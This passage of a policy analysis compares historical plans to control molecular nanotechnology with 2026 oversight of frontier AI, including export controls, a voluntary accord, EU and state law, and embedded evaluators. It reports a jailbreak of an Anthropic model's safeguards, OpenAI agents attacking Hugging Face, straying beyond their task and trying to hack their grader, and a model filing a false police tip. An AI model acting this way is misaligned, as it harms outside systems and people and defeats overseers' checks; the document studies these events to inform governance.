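Drexler considered several ways to stop the technology and rejected them all. He argued that if individual scientists held back, others would do the work, and if democracies banned it, a more repressive state would take the lead. He found a verified worldwide ban more promising but almost impossible to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes, which distinguish work on them from other activities, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps. Inspectors would also be looking for something microscopic. Drexler thought advanced AI would be just as hard to ban, for similar reasons. Only policing "on a totalitarian scale"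 could prevent independent development forever, and he considered that about as dangerous as the technology itself.

He proposed instead that the cooperating democracies develop assemblers first and use their lead to prepare defenses. The public would get limited assemblers, which could make only approved products and copy themselves only a fixed number of times, or not at all. Researchers would run experiments in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, each with a diamond shell around a work space no wider than a human hair. They could send instructions in and get information out, but trying to open the shell would set off a charge that destroyed everything inside. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make what the researchers had designed. The democracies might also destroy their records of how they made the first assemblers, so that others would have to start from the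 beginning.

*Engines of Creation* presents all this as a way to gain time. Lasting protection would come from "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt dangerous replicators. Engineers would develop them by testing defenses against threats inside sealed laboratories. Drexler admitted that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so there would be a period of danger before the shields were ready. He hoped to shorten that period with automated engineering. If machines could design a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would equal a million years of human engineering.

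The political side of the plan is less convincing. Drexler wanted the democracies to reassure their rivals by staying out of other countries' territory and perhaps offering the Soviet Union a role. But he also expected that if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt, the leading power would use its strength to keep opponents from catching up. A rival that read both passages would have little reason to feel reassured. The plan also assumed the politics of 1986, and the Soviet Union dissolved five years later.

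### Rules for developers

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found, took a more modest approach. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for people who might develop the technology. According to version 3.7 of the guidelines, published in June 2000, no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Designers were to make replicators depend on a fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They were also to encrypt each device's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, which would prevent the replicators from evolving.

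The drafters hoped developers would comply voluntarily, encouraged by incentives such as cheaper insurance. They cited the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as proof that advance preparation can work. The biologists of 1975, however, already had the technique they were regulating and could test their fears within a few years. Nobody could test the rules for assemblers, because no assembler existed.

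As a group, the drafters did not endorse any treaty. They argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. This objection is serious if one violator could overwhelm everyone else, but much weaker if defenses existed or if the ban delayed violators long enough for others to build them. In a later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that limits on nuclear weapons have partly worked, but attributes this to the scarcity of the raw materials, whereas a mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is abundant.

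Some people wanted a treaty anyway. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposed an international body, IntelRep, with exclusive control of self-replication. Member states would prosecute anyone who broke its monopoly and screen customers for signs of misuse. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 for giving up the technology altogether, and the writers Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama supported a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

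### A factory that refuses orders

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, opposed a moratorium because they expected it to drive research underground. They wanted to make the technology widely available in a form that nobody could misuse. Their proposed personal nanofactory would be about the size of a microwave oven, and its molecular machinery would be fixed inside and depend on the nanofactory's power supply. It would need permission from a central controller before making anything, and would build only designs that carried the controller's cryptographic signature. If someone disconnected it, it would permanently disable itself.

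Inventors would still have much freedom. They could design products from blocks 1,000 atoms on a side, each of which might contain a motor or a computer. These blocks would be too large to manipulate individual molecules, so nobody could combine them into a new kind of nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder therefore thought regulators could approve many products automatically and concentrate on the few dangerous ones.

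They thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", and compared them to those on smart cards and to digital rights management, which restricts the copying of music and films. Hackers had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999, so the comparison is not very encouraging. Breaking a nanofactory's controls would also be far more serious than copying a film, because whoever did it could make unrestricted factories, each able to make more. Remote monitoring and quick arrests would help, but the system would have to stop everyone who tried to break it.

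It also did nothing about a factory that someone else built from scratch. Phoenix and Treder expected a second project to be much easier than the first, and hoped that cheap, legal nanofactories would give people little reason to start one. That might satisfy companies and hobbyists, but a government that wanted weapons the controller would not approve would still have a reason to build its own factory.

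The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) argued that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks, and that governments would have to create an international administration before the technology arrived. Treder thought this might take as long as twenty years. He also wanted to prevent any one nation, bloc or company from gaining a monopoly, so the new body would have to hold a monopoly that its most powerful members could not take over. KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) quotes him as expecting the system to be extremely difficult to design and even harder to put in place.

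The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years. If both men were right, the administration could come ten years after the technology, even if governments began at once.

### The dispute over feasibility

Governments did not begin controlling molecular nanotechnology, partly because prominent scientists told them there was nothing to control. The most prominent was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. He argued that these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

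Drexler and Smalley argued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and let them react through ordinary chemistry, and he cited cells as proof that molecular machines can build things this way. Smalley answered that the enzymes in cells work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals, and that outside water Drexler had no known chemistry to rely on. He also accused Drexler of frightening children.

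Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler did not defend. But answering Smalley's question about chemistry required experiments, and Drexler had mostly calculations. Cells show that molecular machines are possible, but they don't show that a dry factory could make diamond parts quickly and reliably.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In July 2004 they reported finding no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and they recommended that regulators concentrate on the nanoparticles companies were already making.

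The same summer, Phoenix and Drexler published a paper that undercut the most famous fear, gray goo. As Jacobstein recounts, they argued that manufacturing did not require general-purpose replicators that could find their own energy. A factory could hold specialized machines in fixed positions, like robots on an assembly line. It could make the parts for another factory even though none of its machines could survive outside. Gray goo would then be a weapon that someone had to design on purpose, with considerable difficulty. By this account, the rules of 2000 had focused on a kind of machine that a sensible manufacturer would never need to build, though the danger of cheap weapons remained.

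An American expert panel reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the panel found the reliability of such systems very difficult to predict, found no experiments that could support a prediction, and recommended running some. This was probably the most accurate summary of the evidence, but it gave governments little guidance on whether to prepare.

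### What governments regulated instead

Particles less than 100 nanometers across can behave differently from the same material in bulk. People may inhale them, and some can pass from the blood into the brain. They were a more ordinary danger than self-copying machines, but they were already in sunscreens, fabrics and paints. The European Union has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials since 2013 and chemical companies to supply specific safety data on them since 2020. The United States introduced a reporting rule for manufacturers in 2017.

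Even this oversight developed slowly. Project Syndicate's *Building a Safe Nanotechnology Future* reports that a 2005 review found only about 1 percent of American nanotechnology research money went to highly relevant safety research. Physics Today's *Wanted an agency to lead federal nanotech risks research* reports that twenty federal agencies took part in the national program, and that a National Research Council committee concluded no single agency was accountable for the safety work.

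The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* urged arms control negotiators to take up molecular manufacturing, but they did not, and they would have had little to inspect. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that looked into the risks, distinguishes atomically precise manufacturing, which could make large objects to order, from existing techniques such as folding DNA into shapes or imaging surfaces with scanning tunneling microscopes. Physicists used one of these microscopes in 1989 to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, and researchers have since placed single atoms in working electronic devices, but placing atoms one at a time is far too slow for manufacturing.

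Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that he expected progress to begin with molecular "3D printers" working in solution, which would help build more capable machines and eventually dry nanofactories. As of December 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory. Phoenix's ten-year date passed in 2013, but his thirty-year date is 2033.

### Guessing the chokepoint

The three main plans relied on different things to keep the technology under control.

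| | Drexler, 1986 | Foresight Institute, 2000 | Phoenix and Treder, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could build it | A leading group of states, then others | Companies and laboratories | One well-funded project, then many others |
| Scarce input | Knowledge of how to make the first assemblers | Artificial fuels and broadcast instructions | Approved nanofactories and signed designs |
| Can outsiders see a violation? | Almost never | Sometimes, through audit trails | Yes in approved factories, rarely elsewhere |
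| Who can enforce the rule | The leading states | Developers, insurers and courts | A new international administration |
| Time from warning to rule | No rule after 40 years | No binding rule after 26 years | No administration after 23 years |

Uranium is scarce whether or not a state obeys the rules, but most of the scarce inputs in the table would exist only if the first developer designed its machines to require them. They would therefore constrain that developer's customers but not a rival. The planners could hardly have done better without knowing how the machines would work. An agency created in 1986 to contain free-floating assemblers would have needed a new mission by 2004, when Drexler himself argued that such assemblers were unnecessary.

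The direct cost of a false alarm would have been small. An agency with a budget equal to that of the OPCW's verification work, about €34 million a year, would have spent roughly €680 million over twenty years. If a disaster would cost €1 trillion, that spending would be justified by anything above about a 1 in 1,500 chance of preventing one. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that the technology would arrive in that time and a 10 percent chance that it would then cause such a disaster. An agency with a 50 percent chance of stopping the disaster would have a 1 in 400 chance of being needed and succeeding, which is easily enough. If the agency was probably watching the wrong thing and had only a 10 percent chance of stopping the disaster, the figure would fall to 1 in 2,000, which is too low to justify the money. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a poor guess about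 the chokepoint can matter as much as doubt about the technology.

Restricting research would have had far greater drawbacks than running an office. The ETC Group, an environmental organization, called in 2003 for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. A long moratorium could have delayed development of the fatty particles, about 100 nanometers across, that carry the active ingredient in the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Jacobstein reports that explicit discussion of long-term risks and regulation made the Foresight guidelines harder to accept, even though they were voluntary.

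Waiting is safe only if

time from a visible breakthrough to a dangerous capability > time to build the institution.

Treder estimated that the institution would take twenty years to set up. If a breakthrough led to dangerous factories in five, the world would be unprotected for fifteen. Bostrom proposes building the capacity early and leaving it mostly switched off, but that works only if its builders know what it will have to control. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible favors cheaper preparations. Governments could pay for experiments on the disputed chemistry, draft an agreement, and decide in advance which result would start negotiations, such as a machine that makes working copies of its own parts from simple molecules. But the experiments would also bring the technology closer, and a government that got this result in a military laboratory would have strong reason to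 keep it secret.

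## Oversight of the most capable AI models in 2026

Regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can examine products already on sale, whereas people who planned for molecular nanotechnology had to guess how its machines would work. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

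Computing power is the scarce input to AI because very few factories can make the advanced chips that supply it. This scarcity limits who can train a new frontier model much more than who can copy an old one. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone with enough computers can run it, and no authority can recall the copies. The American measures of 2026 mostly concern models that companies keep on their own servers.

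### Voluntary review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it judged too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws. The company let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies test it, according to *License to model* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer. On June 2 President Trump signed an order on reviewing such models.

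Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

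The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The definition is already narrow in that it tests for hacking ability, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

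In early August officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House. They did not publish it, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that this has left smaller AI companies unhappy. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that the framework excludes open models, which cannot be recalled once released. Even if it covered them, the government might struggle to control them. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the government little legal room to regulate them.

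Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Hiding which models the framework covers is harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, while keeping the tests classified.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

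Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

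At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1.

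The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company for being unwilling to address the problem. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

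Anthropic later published tests to support its position in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

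The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, and the Commerce Department can require a license by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes extending them to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. People who use Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back but never receive the model's weights, so it is far from clear that this is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing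 law did not cover it.

The government stopped a frontier model three days after its release, far faster than the IAEA's board acted on Iran. The Commerce Department could modify a company's behavior, but it had published no standard for how dangerous a model had to be before the government would stop it. It also depended on a company for information, since its evidence reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

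### Whether the voluntary system is a licensing system

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models (Conner, 2026). On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. An article from the Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner's article, *The Many Open Questions*, published in October on the legal site Lawfare, notes that outsiders still could not tell which models the system covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

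A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product in an evening has good reason to agree when the government asks to see a model before release. The arrangement still lacks most of what makes licensing useful, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. It also gives companies that cooperate little protection, since Anthropic showed the government its model before release and lost it anyway. Nobody knows what would happen to a company that refused to submit a model.

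### The accord of September 29

A series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems increased pressure for stronger rules over the summer. On September 29, the White House responded with the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general, not only AI that far exceeds human ability.

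President Trump signed it along with executives from six companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems
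- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The text says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

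The accord has no penalties, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves because "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Inspecting the models is hard, and Black identified the same problem in other industries, but it is possible, since outside evaluators already work with the companies.

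An auditor can make a company's promises more credible, and a board committee makes it harder for directors to claim they weren't told about a problem. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. No government agency has a role in any of the four layers. A company that found a serious danger would decide for itself whether to stop. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Sacks, an adviser to Trump who did not sign it, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

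### European and state laws

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

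The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. A fixed line loses its meaning as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in just over two years. The Commission can, however, designate a model below the line.

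Delays have weakened other parts of the AI Act more than its rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. The main concession for general-purpose models is that developers have until August 2027 to bring those already on sale before August 2025 into compliance. A larger weakness is that the EU can remove a model from its own market but cannot stop an American company from training or using it in California.

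American states have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law lets the state order a company to withdraw a model. Most other state bills deal with narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

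The California fine is at most $1 million per violation. Suppose that breaking a rule let a company launch a model a month early, which was worth $100 million. By the deterrence formula, a $1 million fine would deter the company only if the chance of detection exceeded 100/101, or about 99 percent. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, and the required chance of detection would fall to 100/1,600, or about 6 percent. Lawsuits and bad publicity also discourage violations in both places, but the fine alone would have little effect in California.

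### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

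OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could mean that a warning is published too late to prevent a launch.

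Embedded evaluators can see things that no visiting inspector would, including how staff use unreleased models. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the way American regulators station examiners inside large banks, but bank examiners have more power. They work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, but the company can ignore it or decline to renew the arrangement.

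The authority to oversee the most capable models and the means to do it still mostly belong to different institutions. METR has much of the means but no authority. The Commerce Department has considerable authority, if courts accept its use of export law, but it sees mostly what companies show it. The European Commission comes closest to having both, though only for models sold in Europe and only since August.

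The table compares these arrangements. The last row counts from May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some researchers had given similar warnings decades earlier.

| | US federal government | European Union | California | Embedded evaluators |
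|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that volunteer; any developer, under export law | Developers that offer models in the EU | Large developers of frontier models | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| What it can see | Models that companies submit | Documents and, on demand, the model | Safety plans and incident reports | Internal work, within agreed limits |
| Can it stop a model? | Yes, but the legal basis is disputed | Yes, in the European market | No | No |
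| Penalty | Fines or prison under export law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Publicity |
| Time from the 2023 warning | 3 years to voluntary review; no binding rule for frontier models | 3 years 2 months to enforcement | 2 years 7 months | 3 years 4 months |

### Two incidents

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. By early August OpenAI had published details of how the agents coordinated, according to Nolan. Duball summarizes a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns months before the attack. Executives had wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

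The people who knew about the weakness could not stop the tests. Executives could have, but they did not, and no outside evaluator or agency could overrule them. An embedded evaluator might have seen the warnings and published them, but OpenAI's arrangement for embedded evaluators began only in November and gives them no power to halt a test.

The authorities that could act after the attack had tools designed for use against human hackers. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. The main federal hacking law requires proof that the access was intentional, which is difficult to establish if agents did something their developer never asked for. In a class action in a San Francisco court, lawyers instead accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. A lawsuit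 can make a company pay for harm, and the prospect of one may make it more careful, but a court would hear the case only after the damage was done.

The federal government withdrew Fable 5 within three days because researchers had demonstrated a way around its safeguards, but its main response to a series of actual intrusions was a voluntary accord.

The other incident caused much less harm but took longer to come to light. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. *Fortune* reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed it on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*,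 along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. The company judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic was therefore the developer, the investigator and the only body that could promptly change how it ran its tests. The police could investigate a false report, but they had no way of knowing that an AI model had written this one. Anthropic deserves some credit for its disclosure, since an outsider might never have traced the tip. The disclosure also shows how much the public depends on a company's willingness to look for and admit its own mistakes.

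Neither incident fits an oversight system that concentrates on new releases. A model can cause harm during testing or internal use, before anyone reviews the finished product. Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025 and was far from the frontier, so it is unlikely to have counted as a covered model. State reporting rules would not have helped much either. California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it does not apply during two months in which nobody notices one. The law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer qualify too.

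### Competing bills

Several members of Congress want to replace the improvised system with a law. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*. It would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. This would stop an administration from keeping a report to itself, but it would not make companies find incidents sooner.

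Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stronger measures in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the ban would cover systems already in use. Any ban that takes effect before superintelligence exists has to rely on signs of it, and signs broad enough to give early warning will probably cover some useful products. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

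Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which *Politico* published on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

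The draft is more cautious than Amodei's public position in June. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him calling for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the Commerce Department's letter. He wanted the tests to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block models that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after losing two models to a letter that gave it 90 minutes. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for a new technology. Evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe is likely to be incomplete and mostly in the developer's hands, and by the time the danger is plainly imminent, somebody may already have copied or used the model.

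None of these proposals has become law. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete. This is an unusually fast case of the Collingridge dilemma, because companies release each new generation of models before Congress has finished debating the previous one.

### The case against stronger rules

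The most common objection is that American rules bind American companies, and if those companies slow down, Chinese developers may catch up. The Fable 5 episode gives this some support. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the withdrawal took this ability away from Anthropic's customers while a Chinese competitor still offered it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese companies gained ground. Rozenshtein adds that controls on foreign nationals could drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

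This is a strong argument against withdrawing a model whose abilities are already widely available, but a weaker one against audits and incident reports, which need not delay a launch. If American developers were six months ahead, a 30-day review would take up at most about a sixth of their lead, and less if they used the time for other preparations. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do. Agreements between the United States and China, which might ease the problem, are still at an early stage.

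Complying with rules also costs money, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. A $10 million audit would take 10 percent of the annual revenue of a company that earned $100 million, but only 0.02 percent for one that earned $50 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep out competitors. The secret framework already favors them, because officials explained it only to the leading developers. The accord lets six companies write safety standards for the industry, and Anthropic has drafted a law that would govern its rivals. Exempting small companies reduces the problem. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties wouldn't cover a small company that built a dangerous model, but few small companies can currently afford to train a frontier model.

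Opponents also doubt that officials can judge which flaws matter. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need fixing, and asks whether the government can now shut down an American laboratory whenever someone finds one. If it can, companies may become reluctant to let outsiders test their models or to share the results, which would deprive regulators of information they need for oversight.

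The danger of abuse is the hardest objection to dismiss, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it withdrew the company's models. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other models with similar abilities. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld another version by two votes to one.

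The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or blocking a company while approving a competitor that the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but either would be difficult to detect under a secret framework. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) likewise criticizes the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

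This objection applies more to discretion than to regulation. Published criteria, written reasons and quick court review would make abuse harder and make it clearer to developers what they have to do. A temporary power to withdraw a model, which would lapse unless a judge confirmed it, could preserve most of the speed the government showed in June. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, so the legal challenge came from a customer, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models and which sued the government over the order that same month.

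## Attempts to agree on a slower pace of AI development

Reviewing or withdrawing one AI model does not slow work on its successor. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, rather than asking their employers to stop, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

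### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

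Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these faults, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

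His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who could confirm that it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but the other steps need the agreement of competitors and governments.

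### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

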